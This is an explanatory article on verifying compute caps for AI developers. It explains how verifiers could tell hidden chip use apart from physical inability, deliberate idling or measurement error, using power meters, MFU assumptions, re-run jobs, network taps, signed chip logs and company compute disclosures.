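# How to tell evasion of a compute cap from physical inability to use the allowed capacity

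## What a compute cap limits and why a shortfall is ambiguous

A compute cap limits the computing power that an AI developer, whether a company or a state, may own, or may use in a given period or for a given purpose. Proposals for such caps start from the fact that developers train and run the most capable AI systems on thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. Outsiders can count chips and buildings more easily than they can inspect algorithms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, rates high-end chips as fairly specialised to large-scale AI and as having a large physical footprint, and rates the footprint of datasets and algorithms as small.

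Rivals have little reason to accept a cap that nobody can check, so proposals usually include a verifier (an inspectorate, an auditor or a rival state) that compares the developer's declarations with what its hardware could have done. The two will seldom match exactly. Chips break, wait for electricity, sit in reserve or run inefficient software, so the verifier can account for less computation than the site could have delivered. A developer that conceals a forbidden job produces the same gap, and the verifier cannot tell from the total alone which explanation is correct.

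### Chips, operations and chip-hours

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, which mostly consists of multiplying and adding large blocks of numbers. A single multiplication or addition of two numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Chips are commonly compared with Nvidia's H100, and Baker and colleagues, in a cost estimate, take its peak speed as 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP per second. That is the speed for 8-bit numbers, and the speed for 16-bit numbers is about half that. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, so an H100 chip-hour could yield at most about 7.1 × 10^18 FLOP at the 8-bit speed.

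No real job reaches a chip's theoretical peak, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Model FLOP utilization, or MFU, is the share of that peak that goes into the operations the model needs. Baker and colleagues describe an MFU of around 50% as already common in training. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP, the size above which the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on a model's provider, takes about 2.8 million H100 chip-hours, or a little under 12 days on 10,000 chips. At an MFU of 25%, it takes twice as long. Converting chip-hours to FLOP therefore requires knowing the MFU, which is one reason honest accounts fail to add up.

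Data centres also hold chips of several makes and generations. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) converts them into H100-equivalents before adding them, so a chip that does the work of two H100s counts as two. Choosing the ratio takes some judgement, because a newer chip may be four times as fast at one task and only twice as fast at another. A poor choice will later look like missing or surplus computation. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues) cites an estimate from the research firm Epoch AI of about 20 million AI chips in the world's data centres in 2026, a number that should double roughly every nine months.

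### What the different caps limit

An ownership cap limits the number of chips a party holds, whether or not they run. A developer exceeds it by holding more than the permitted number, at declared or hidden sites, and falls short of it by holding fewer. Baker and colleagues point out that the verifier of such a cap needs no information about how the chips are used. The verifier asks the developer to declare its holdings, then looks for large clusters missing from the declaration. Idleness could still matter if the rules stop counting burnt-out chips toward the cap, because the developer may then replace them and somebody has to confirm that the old chips are beyond repair.

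A claim that chips sat idle matters mainly under usage caps, which limit the computation itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines a cap on single training runs, under which the total computation used to train one model must stay below an agreed threshold. A run over the threshold breaks the rule even if the developer spreads it over many sites, and Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of only about 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run. Staying well below the threshold is not in itself evidence of either evasion or inability, since no developer has to train a large model. In their scheme, a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did and the verifier confirms as much of it as possible. The operator then has to show that the chip-hours left unconfirmed are too few for a violation.

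Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and a developer holds 100,000 H100s for 90 days. The chips offer 216 million chip-hours, worth about 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP at an MFU of 50%. If the verifier can account for 85% of that, the remaining 15% could hold a run of about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over the threshold. If the developer then proves that a third of the remainder belongs to racks without power, the rest could hold only about 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer has then shown that it could not have broken the rule at that site, even though it has not explained what the other unaccounted-for chips were doing.

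A cap can also limit the share of compute that goes into AI research. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that the leading companies spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research whose results they publish. Together, these minimums limit research on making models more capable to 5% of compute. A developer that exceeds this limit will miss at least one of the minimums, but a developer can also miss a minimum without doing any forbidden research, because it has too few customers.

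Whether a developer complies can then depend on whether idle chips count in the total. For example, a developer might have 100 units of installed compute, of which 56 serve customers, 20 do safety research, 4 do capabilities research and 20 stand idle. If only the 80 running units count, the shares are exactly 70%, 25% and 5%, and the developer complies. If all 100 installed units count, customers get 56% and safety 20%, and the developer misses both minimums. If the 20 units reported as idle were actually running capabilities experiments, that research used 24% of the compute instead of 5%. The same proposal contains a stricter stopgap, which requires all compute in use to serve outside customers and the rest to stand idle. The verifier then has to check that the remaining chips are really unused.

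### From allowed capacity to accounted-for use

Arguments about caps often confuse five quantities. Allowed capacity is what the cap permits. Installed capacity is what all the chips on site could compute if they all ran at their rated speed. Usable capacity is the part of installed capacity that can run, given power, cooling, working parts and software. Used capacity is what the chips computed, and accounted-for use is the part of used capacity that the verifier has confirmed. The figures in the table are again invented and represent a developer's average over one month under a usage cap.

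| Quantity | H100-equivalents | Drop from the line above | What can cause the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 100,000 | – | – |
| Installed | 90,000 | 10,000 | Chips that the developer never bought or never received |
| Usable | 70,000 | 20,000 | Missing power or cooling, failed parts, software faults |
| Used | 60,000 | 10,000 | Reserves, lack of customers, a decision to hold back |
| Accounted for | 55,000 | 5,000 | Hidden use, errors of measurement |

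The verifier reads the allowed figure in the agreement, counts the installed chips and calculates the accounted-for figure itself. At the start, it has only the developer's word for the two figures between installed and accounted-for. The developer explains the drop from 90,000 installed chips to 55,000 accounted for by saying that 20,000 could not run, 10,000 had no work to do and the last 5,000 are a bookkeeping difference. A developer with something to hide could inflate any of these three numbers.

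The shortfall is 35,000 against installed capacity and 45,000 against the allowance. The smaller figure is relevant to evasion, because a developer cannot run a secret job on chips it does not own. The larger one is relevant to whether the allowance suits its holder. The allowance is not always the largest figure in the table. Under a usage cap, a developer can own far more chips than it is allowed to use, and must then leave some idle to comply. A secret data centre does not appear in the table, because it adds to the developer's real holdings without creating a shortfall at the declared sites. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task from accounting for the use of known ones.

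### Four explanations of a shortfall

A gap between installed capacity and accounted-for use can come from hidden use, physical inability to use the capacity, a choice not to use it, or measurement error. Each should leave somewhat different traces.

| Explanation | Chip counts | Power | Workload records | Staff testimony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden use | Chips present and in working order, or missing from the site | The draw of a busy cluster | Hours without a job, or declared jobs that a verifier cannot reproduce | A few people know of work outside the records; others may notice chips they cannot book |
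| Physical inability | Chips present, but some fail a test or have no connection | Low, and unable to rise | Crashed jobs, repairs, no jobs assigned to the affected racks | Technicians and suppliers independently describe the same fault |
| Choice | Chips present and working | Low, but rises on request | Short queues, or chips on standby | Managers can explain the decision and date it |
| Measurement error | Counts match the declaration | Busy, and consistent with the declared jobs within the meter's error | Complete, and jobs reproduce when the verifier repeats them | Staff know of no missing job; engineers may complain of poor efficiency |

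Power is the most useful of these for a first sorting of the possible explanations. High power draw that the records don't explain suggests hidden use or measurement error, while low draw suggests that the operator can't use the chips or has chosen not to. This inference holds only if the meter covers every power supply to the building, which Baker and colleagues think inspectors may need to confirm on site.

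When chips are not running, the obvious next step is to ask the developer to switch them on. If they run, the developer either chose not to use them earlier or has repaired them since. If they don't run, something is wrong with them today, but they may have worked last month. Explaining a past shortfall therefore requires dated repair records as well as this test.

When chips are busy, a mistaken assumption about model FLOP utilization (MFU) can look very much like a secret job. Baker and colleagues explain that a verifier would want to assume a high MFU because a developer that ran its software better than expected would otherwise gain computation that nobody accounts for. But an honest developer may not reach the assumed figure. If the verifier assumes 50% and the developer gets 35%, then 30% of the expected computation seems to be missing, even though every chip ran a declared job at every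 hour. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier assume the best MFU achievable in practice, not a large overestimate, and offer the developer technical help to reach it. Repeating the check at other sites and with a different method should also help, because an error in the method ought to affect every site where the verifier uses it and shift when the method changes, whereas a hidden job runs on particular chips at particular times.

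Testimony is harder to weigh. Baker and colleagues list the people who would know about undeclared work at a known cluster: the researchers and engineers who do the work or alter compliant activity to hide it, the officials who order it, the specialists who evade the monitoring, and the staff who manage the cluster. Large AI projects involve hundreds of employees, so many people may know. They also concede that a developer with loyal staff and strict limits on what each person knows might get every accomplice to lie. Genuine inability requires no secrecy. Technicians, the equipment supplier and the electricity company would know about a failed transformer, so the claim looks doubtful if none of them has heard of it.

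The explanations can also be true together. A developer could use a real fault in one hall to hide a secret job in the next, or report 15,000 dead chips when only 5,000 have failed. Proof that some chips failed is therefore not enough, and the verifier has to establish how many chip-hours the faults account for and compare that number with the whole shortfall.

### Caps in late 2026

The most detailed proposal for limits between states is Plan A, which AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country begins by publicly declaring its compute, and the training of new models stops for a time. The two governments then take joint control of the supply of new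 chips, trace the existing ones and move them to data centres that the other side's auditors may enter, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others verify. The main reason for thinking this feasible, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the plan, is that about 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that a country could declare.

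The compute cap still allows rapid growth. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong, quotes terms that limit growth in the participating countries' total production of robots and compute to fourfold a year and set a United States cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. That is about 250 times the number of AI chips in the whole world in 2026, though the two counts use different units. A separate ceiling on how capable AI systems may become, which both countries raise together, slows AI progress more than the compute cap does.

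Plan A also gives some idea of how large a shortfall would be alarming. It estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, it also calculates that a state working in secret on the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If hidden use explained all of a 15% shortfall inside the monitored data centres, secret work would have roughly ten times as much computing power as that 1.5% provides.

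Other proposals address companies within one country. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. AI Futures Project responded by proposing the minimum shares for customers and safety research. In November, Dean and Larsen proposed a design for regular disclosures of how companies divide their compute among uses, including idle chips. Fist, Khan and colleagues are more reserved in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. If pacing proves necessary, they would define thresholds at which automated AI research becomes dangerous and then give companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest work, but they say they are not certain the benefits outweigh the costs.

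A limited search of the news up to early December 2026 found no binding cap on a developer's compute in force. The EU's 10^25 threshold triggers duties, but a developer may cross it. Semafor's *OpenAI to spend more on data centers* reports that New York has enacted the first statewide moratorium on data centres in the United States, but the moratorium restricts building in one state, not what a developer may own or use elsewhere. Six companies have also signed an accord on AI with the White House. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (3 December) lists commitments that include an external auditor by the end of 2026 and minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027, but no limit on compute. If the search missed nothing, no verifier has yet had to rule on a disputed shortfall under a compute cap, so practical experience has to come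 from other fields.

### Why inability matters when it breaches nothing

A developer that cannot run its chips has broken no rule, so a verifier whose only task was to catch cheating could stop once it had ruled out hidden use. The parties to an agreement would want to know more, partly because a shortfall affects the balance between them. The LessWrong review predicts that the joint cap on robots and compute will be the hardest part of Plan A to negotiate, because the United States and China have no obvious formula to settle on. Equal allowances would have unequal effects if one side had electricity for only three-fifths of its chips. Astral Codex Ten says one of China's reasons to sign is that an enforced tie would suit the side that is behind, but whether there is a tie depends on how much compute each side can actually run.

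Allowances also need revision, and the right change depends on why capacity went unused. If a developer leaves a fifth of its allowance unused year after year, the other parties can argue for cutting it. A cut would be reasonable if the developer has lost the capacity permanently, but harsh if it is waiting for a substation that is six months late. The developer will stress how much it could run when defending its allowance and how little when explaining a shortfall. A verifier can compare the two sets of statements if it keeps them.

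Unused capacity could also speed up AI progress if a developer brought it into use. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes a related objection to Plan A, in which compute keeps growing while software progress pauses. Under the plan, total compute rises about a hundredfold by 2033 and a further hundredfold by 2040. AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors) about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an intelligence explosion would therefore be about 25 times as fast as it would have been without the extra compute, and in 2040 about 600 times. Forethought's objection concerns growing stocks of chips rather than idle ones, but much of the reasoning carries over. By the same ratio, a developer that doubled its running compute by activating dormant chips would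 make an intelligence explosion about 1.6 times as fast.

How soon a developer could use its idle chips depends on why they are idle. Chips that it has chosen to leave off may need only a command to start. Fixing a software fault might take days, getting spare parts perhaps weeks, and connecting a site to the grid could take years. Chips that have failed beyond repair can never be used again. Two developers may therefore both truthfully report 20,000 idle chips, even though one of them could have all of its chips running by that evening.

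## Compute accounting with power meters and repeated workloads

A power meter can show that a hall of chips was busy, but the verifier of a usage cap also needs to know how much of that activity the declared jobs explain. Compute accounting compares the computation that a site's hardware performed in a given period with the computation that the verified jobs from that period required. The closer the two totals are, the less room remains for an undeclared job. Baker and colleagues describe a version that relies on sensors outside the chips, such as electricity meters. A verifier could add these sensors to existing data centres, and their readings would not pass through chips or software that the developer controls.

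### Metering the chips and re-running the jobs

The verifier starts by counting active chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest an electricity meter on the power supply to each server, with tamper-evident packaging and cameras to reveal interference. A few ordinary meters could cover a whole data centre, but the verifier would have to estimate and subtract the power used by cooling, networking and ordinary processors. Metering every chip separately reduces the error in that estimate but may mean altering thousands of servers. The readings also have to be frequent or come at unpredictable times, so that a developer can't slow its chips just before each one.

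Idle chips draw power too, so the verifier has to decide what counts as active. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that an idle Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, drew 63 to 96 watts, with the highest reading just after a heavy job. A chip waiting for the rest of its cluster to recover from a fault may also draw enough power to count as active while computing nothing useful.

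The verifier then checks that the declared jobs ran. During training, developers save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the unfinished model. The verifier picks random pairs of consecutive checkpoints, repeats the training between them and checks whether it gets the same result. For a model already in service, the verifier reruns a random sample of prompts and compares the answers. To protect trade secrets, this work could take place on a small cluster that both sides guard.

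Checking a sample takes little compute compared with the original work. Cankaya calculates the chance of catching false records in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). If a share p of the records is false and every check of a false record exposes it, then n random checks find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Three hundred checks have a 95% chance of catching a developer that falsified 1% of its records, and 3,000 checks have the same chance at 0.1%. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the site.

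Even a job that the developer reported honestly may not repeat exactly, because chips round their results and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. Cankaya proposes that the developer record the chip model, the software versions, how it divided the job among chips and how many requests it processed together. He has written a program that uses such records to reproduce the output of Qwen3 4B, a small language model, bit for bit, though he has not yet optimised it for speed.

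A successful repeat shows that the declared job produces the declared result. The verifier must also confirm how much computation the job needed, because a developer could declare the same job twice or pad its code with operations that its chips never performed. Baker and colleagues would look for duplicates, inspect the code for unused operations and ask for intermediate results as well as final ones. They expect padded code to be harder to catch than duplicates. Once the verifier has accepted the job, it can calculate the number of operations from the model's design or count them with software during the repeat.

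### Converting operations into chip-hours

The meters count chip-hours and the repeated jobs give a number of operations, so the verifier has to convert one into the other. Baker and colleagues offer three ways of doing this. The simplest, their option A, assumes that the developer ran its declared jobs efficiently:

*chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × MFU)*

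Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and the verifier examines a period of 30 days. The developer has 72 million chip-hours available in that period, and a chip running at peak speed performs 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP per hour. The meters show that 60 million chip-hours were active and 12 million idle. The verifier has confirmed declared jobs totalling 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

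If the verifier assumes an MFU of 50%, an active chip-hour should yield 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP, so the declared jobs account for 40 million chip-hours and leave 20 million active chip-hours unexplained. At the same efficiency, those 20 million could have run a hidden job of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. But if the declared jobs ran at an MFU of only 33.3%, each chip-hour yielded 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP and the jobs needed all 60 million active chip-hours, leaving none unexplained.

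| Assumed MFU | Chip-hours explained | Active chip-hours left open | Room for a hidden job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 million | 20 million | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 45% | 44.4 million | 15.6 million | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 40% | 50 million | 10 million | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 33.3% | 60 million | 0 | 0 |

Each percentage point added to the assumed MFU allows for another 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP of hidden work. If 300 random checks, spread evenly over the declared computation, all come back clean, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of that computation is false. That 1% is 7 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of the hidden work that one percentage point of MFU allows. For this site, improving the MFU estimate would reduce the verifier's uncertainty about hidden work more than repeating more jobs would.

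The figure for a chip's peak speed can also be wrong. A chip maker from the developer's own country might understate it, so Baker and colleagues would estimate it by comparing the chip with known ones or, for more precision, by taking a sample apart and scanning its circuits. The right peak also depends on the number format. A verifier that used an H100's 8-bit figure for a 16-bit job would attribute half as many chip-hours to the job as it should.

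This calculation does not use the 12 million idle chip-hours. If the meters are reliable, those chips were not running a hidden job, so their idleness is not evidence of evasion. The meters do not show whether the chips were broken, without power or switched off.

### Why inefficient developers look guilty

The verifier has a good reason to assume a high MFU. A second developer with the same site could have run its declared jobs at an MFU of 50%, finished them in 40 million chip-hours and used the other 20 million for a secret job. Its meters would also show 60 million active chip-hours, and its verified work would also come to 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Because both totals match the first developer's, the verifier needs some other kind of evidence to tell the two apart. Without it, assuming an MFU of 33.3% clears both developers and misses the secret job, while assuming 50% accuses both, including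 the first developer, which ran no secret job.

Baker and colleagues recommend a realistic MFU, which could come from results on similar jobs and clusters or from a model of the hardware. They accept that large errors may remain, since the share of a chip's peak in use varies from below 1% to around 90% with the type of job, hardware and software. In the example, the verifier could exclude a hidden job of 10^25 FLOP only if it assumed an MFU of no more than about 38%, which is less than five percentage points above the true figure. A single estimate for the whole site is unlikely to be that accurate, so the verifier would need one for each type of job. Some jobs also run inefficiently for good commercial reasons. For instance, a service that has to answer its customers quickly may give up throughput.

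Timing the repeated jobs would give a more specific estimate. If a sample of the declared training, repeated on the same type of chip, runs at 33.3%, the verifier knows the submitted code is slow. The verifier still has to establish that the developer used this code during the month in question, not a faster version that would have left chip-hours to spare.

The offer of technical help is more useful for checking future compute use than for explaining the past gap. If engineers raised the developer's MFU to 50%, the same 60 million active chip-hours should produce 10.8 × 10^25 FLOP of verified work in the following month. That rise would suggest that inefficiency caused the earlier gap, but a developer could get the same result by ending a secret job when the engineers arrived. If verified work did not rise even though the code ran faster and the chips were just as busy, hidden use would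 become much more likely. Helping a rival also means giving it technology. Baker and colleagues think that payment could make this acceptable, and that the possible gains are limited because many training runs already reach a high enough MFU.

Cloud companies face the same problem when they calculate how much compute each customer has used. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) estimates this by multiplying peak speed, utilization, active seconds and the number of chips. Where the company has not measured utilization, it can apply a default to the hours it billed. With a default of 50%, a customer that used the 60 million chip-hours in the example would appear to have performed 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP. Its real total was 7.2 × 10^25, so an inefficient customer would appear to exceed a cap of 10^26 FLOP even though it had complied.

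### Estimating operations from energy

Option B avoids the assumption that the developer's software was efficient. Every operation consumes energy, so the verifier measures the power draw and converts it into operations:

*total operations = ∫ power × operations per unit of energy dt*

The integral adds up the operations performed over the period. A chip that spends two-thirds of its time waiting for data should use less energy than one that computes continuously, so an inefficient developer would no longer appear to have done work it never did.

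The total from the meter includes operations that the model doesn't strictly need. When memory is short, developers often discard intermediate results during training and compute them again later. Hardware FLOP utilization, or HFU, counts these repeated operations, while MFU leaves them out. The verifier therefore scales up the declared work:

*operations accounted for = declared model operations × (HFU ÷ MFU)*

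Suppose the power readings in the example imply 9.6 × 10^25 operations. A training step usually takes about as much compute as three forward passes, because the backward pass takes about twice as much as the forward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass adds a fourth. The ratio of HFU to MFU is then 4/3, and the verified 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP accounts for the whole total. If the verifier cautiously assumes a ratio of 1, which treats every operation as necessary, 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP appear unexplained.

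Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties agree on a maximum ratio for the developer to stay below. Honest developers would then know in advance how much recomputation they could justify. A maximum of 1 would leave the least room for hiding work, but it would forbid recomputation and make training much less efficient. The rule would have little effect on running finished models, which normally involves no recomputation. A generous limit for training and a strict one for everything else would probably cause the fewest disputes, although the verifier would then have to know which chips were being used for training.

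The larger difficulty is converting energy to operations, which an agreed ratio doesn't solve. Kimpson and colleagues measured this on A100 chips and found that an operation used between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a 25-fold range. Most of the range came from the number format. With everything else equal, the format that used the most energy per operation used 13.5 times as much as the one that used the least. The values being multiplied changed the energy by almost another factor of two, since a chip uses less energy when it multiplies zeros. An outside meter can't detect the format or the values.

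They then worked out how much hidden work a power reading could fail to exclude, as a share of what the machine could do in the declared format. Two limits apply, and the smaller one decides:

*energy limit = h × (highest − lowest cost of a declared operation) ÷ cost of a hidden operation + overhead allowance*

*capacity limit = (1 − h) × speed of the hidden format ÷ speed of the declared format*

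Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work occupies. The energy limit grows with h because the verifier must allow for the declared work having used a lot of energy, and a developer that did it with less can use the difference for other work. The capacity limit shrinks as h grows because declared work leaves less of the machine free. The overhead allowance covers uncertainty about how much power idle chips draw.

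Even if the verifier knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, each operation could have used anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, while a hidden operation on 8-bit numbers could use as little as 0.51. Energy and capacity both limit the amount of hidden work, and the two limits are equal when the declared work fills 42% of the machine. The energy limit is then 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51, or 0.90, plus about 0.26 for overhead. The capacity limit is 0.58 × 2. Both come to 1.16, so the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because the chip runs 8-bit work twice as fast as 16-bit work.

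That upper bound is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that every uncertain quantity favours the cheat. But Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that hid at least 41%, so the problem is more than theoretical. The bound falls to 5.9% in the strictest case they consider, where the verifier can repeat the declared work under the operating conditions it observed. If the same percentage held for the 100,000-chip site, up to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP could be hidden there. The verifier could then rule out the example's hidden job of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, but not one of 10^25 FLOP.

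Baker and colleagues had hoped that a verifier could model the relationship between power and operations for any given workload with only a small error. The A100 results suggest that the verifier would need to know a good deal about the workload to do this. Those results come from laboratory tests that used the chip's own energy counter instead of an outside meter, so nobody has yet shown that the 5.9% figure is achievable in a working data centre.

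### Recognising a job by its physical signature

Option C compares patterns instead of totals. Each type of job has a physical signature, such as the way its power draw or its network traffic rises and falls over time. The verifier counts the active chip-hours and accepts those whose signature matches a verified job:

*chip-hours accounted for = chip-hours with the expected physical signature*

This could help distinguish an honest developer from a cheating one. If all 60 million active chip-hours match the signature of the declared training, recorded at its real, slow speed, the claim of inefficiency becomes much more believable. If 20 million of them look different, the developer would have to explain what the chips were doing during those hours.

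Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier learn the signatures by running the declared jobs on its own similar chips, or that the developer derive them from a model of the workload. But the verifier's chips may behave differently from the developer's or may have been tampered with. A developer might also find a way to finish a job in fewer chip-hours without changing its signature, and use the saved time for something else.

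Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a version of this idea in which the verifier records the signatures on the developer's own chip. He clamped a current sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The permitted states were reading prompts, generating text and standing idle. He trained a statistical model to recognize these states, with no examples of forbidden training, and the model then flagged every five-second stretch that looked different from them.

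The method caught at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. On a separate test day, when short bursts of training alternated with permitted work, it detected all 188 bursts that counted toward the result, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity.

One false alarm in nine hours is a good result for one chip, but 100,000 chips would produce too many to investigate individually. The alarm came during 8.35 hours of idling, and at that rate the 12 million idle chip-hours in the example would produce about 1.4 million false alarms in a month. The verifier would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips departing from their declared work at the same time, as they would in a large hidden training run. Kimpson did not test the sensor on several chips at once, and his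 model had 168 million parameters, far fewer than leading systems have.

The recordings of permitted work are the weak point. Signatures drift, and in one trial, a monitor using a reference from a single day wrongly flagged 29% of the text generation recorded on other days. When Kimpson left idling out of the reference, the alarm stayed on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. A verifier would notice that mistake immediately, but would be less likely to notice if the developer ran training while the recordings were being made. When only about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold contained training, the monitor missed one form of disguised training entirely and stayed quiet during permitted work. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors supervise the recordings and regularly test the monitor with work that it ought to flag. Testing with ordinary training isn't enough, because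 the compromised monitor still caught almost all of it.

An alarm means only that the chip's activity did not match the declaration. In the experiment, undeclared test programs that did no AI work, such as plain matrix multiplication, kept the alarm on 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation and may have an innocent cause.

A verifier could instead train a classifier to recognise forbidden work. Gargiulo and Kulp did this with recordings of a chip's current, according to Kimpson, and their classifier distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy on families of models it had not seen. Detection dropped to between 48% and 88% against one disguise that the classifier had not learned, although an additional test raised it to at least 98%. When Kimpson applied their published classifiers to his own recordings,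 one labelled all the permitted prompt-reading as training. A developer that had declared everything would again have looked guilty, this time because the classifier had been trained on someone else's workloads.

### Network taps and devices beside the chips

Power meters record how heavily the chips were used. A network tap records the large amounts of data that chips exchange with one another and with the outside world, copying the traffic without interrupting it. Baker and colleagues treat taps as a separate layer of verification, which a country could use alongside meters or instead of them.

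In Cankaya's design, the tap sits on the link between a group of AI servers and the rest of the data centre. It converts each batch of traffic into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, and sends only the hash to the verifier. The developer keeps the traffic or the means to reproduce it. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The developer must feed the matching data into a sealed computing room at the site, where machines belonging to the developer, the verifier and a third party each repeat the job and compare their answers. If the developer can't produce data that match a hash, it fails the check. If the data match but the repeated job gives a different answer, the cause may be a false declaration or a technical fault, so the parties need to agree beforehand on how to investigate.

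Taps would also help the verifier estimate efficiency. The rounding in a job's output depends on how many requests the chips processed together and which software they used, so a verifier who reproduces the output exactly can find out how the job was run and calculate how busy it should have kept the chips. This job-specific estimate would replace a general assumption about MFU and make it harder for a developer to submit slow code after running fast code. Cankaya's version of compute accounting would then compare a simulation of the hardware with the text or training updates the real hardware produced. Other researchers are developing this step, but they had not published their work when he wrote.

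Cankaya doubts that totals such as training FLOP are enough to uncover secret AI development, and wants evidence that identifies every job. His criticism applies mainly to agreements on which models a developer may run and for what purpose. If the agreement caps total computation, the verifier needs to know the total. A cap on one purpose, such as research into more capable models, would need the more detailed evidence.

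Some of the equipment already exists for other uses. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, has used 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy, timestamp and store trading traffic. Cankaya considers calculating hashes at high speed a mostly solved research problem, though he knows of no commercial product that does it the way his design requires. The design also needs a filter that removes secret messages hidden in the timing and labelling of network traffic. The most advanced filter of this kind so far ran on a reprogrammed network switch, and nobody has built the dedicated circuit that he thinks a treaty would need. He aims for the additional equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

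Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would move the checking closer to the chip. Baker and colleagues cite them as an example of the network-tap approach. In this approach, devices vetted by both sides intercept the data passing between chips and check it for conflicts with the declared jobs. Simpler devices could fit existing hardware, but the strongest would require manufacturers to redesign the equipment that surrounds the chip, so they would arrive with future hardware and do little for the millions of chips already in use.

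### Proving that a chip was idle

The AI chips could also keep records. Baker and colleagues describe chips that log traces of their activity for confidential analysis, and they expect such built-in features to eventually give the smallest margin of error. The log could include the hours when the chip had no work, and a digital signature could show which chip made the record and that nobody had changed it since. The log could also separate the time an active chip spent computing from the time it spent waiting. In the example, this would show directly whether the extra 20 million chip-hours went to a slow job or a secret one.

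A signed log can still be false if the developer controls the software that writes it. One possible defence is to write the log inside a secure enclave, a protected part of the processor that the rest of the computer is not supposed to be able to alter. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) points out that researchers have repeatedly broken the enclaves made by Intel and AMD, and that Nvidia's equivalent does not fully protect against well-resourced attackers. Cankaya would rely on separate devices that check one another instead of trying to build advanced chips that two rival states could both trust. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about such chips, but say countries might have to replace those whose security is too weak.

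Signed records are also more useful for some idle chips than for others. A chip on standby can sign a record every few minutes showing that it is idle, but a chip that has no power or has failed completely can't sign anything. Its log would stop, just as it would if the developer had disconnected the chip from the logging system and put it to work elsewhere. Developers with the best excuse for idle capacity might therefore have the least digital evidence to support it. To distinguish an unpowered or failed chip from a diverted one, the verifier would need a meter reading close to zero and an inspector who could find the chip in its rack.

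For chips that do have power, Cankaya describes a test that doesn't rely on the chips' own activity records. The verifier fills the memory with random data and then asks for pieces of it at unpredictable moments. A chip whose memory is full of this data has no room for a model. The developer can't easily keep the data on another machine, because the answers would take too long. Reading from a server's own memory takes about 0.1 microseconds, while fetching from another server takes one or two. Filling the working memory of a whole group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their storage drives would take hours, so the test suits chips that the developer expects to leave idle for days.

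Amodo Design, an engineering company that also supplied the hardware for Kimpson's experiment, has begun testing the memory-filling step. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet shown that a device on the network can reliably distinguish one server's memory from another's by timing the answers. The current sensor in Kimpson's experiment is further along. It recognised idling as one of the permitted states and raised one false alarm in more than eight hours of idling, without needing anything from the chip.

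## Company disclosures that report idle compute

Most of the equipment for compute accounting exists only as designs or prototypes, but a company could start sooner by publishing how it divides its compute and letting an outside auditor check the figures against internal records. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, recommends such reports as a first step toward slowing the development of the most capable models. A week later, Dean and Larsen set out a procedure for producing them. The published figures include idle compute, so a company has to state how much of its chip capacity did no work and be able to justify that figure.

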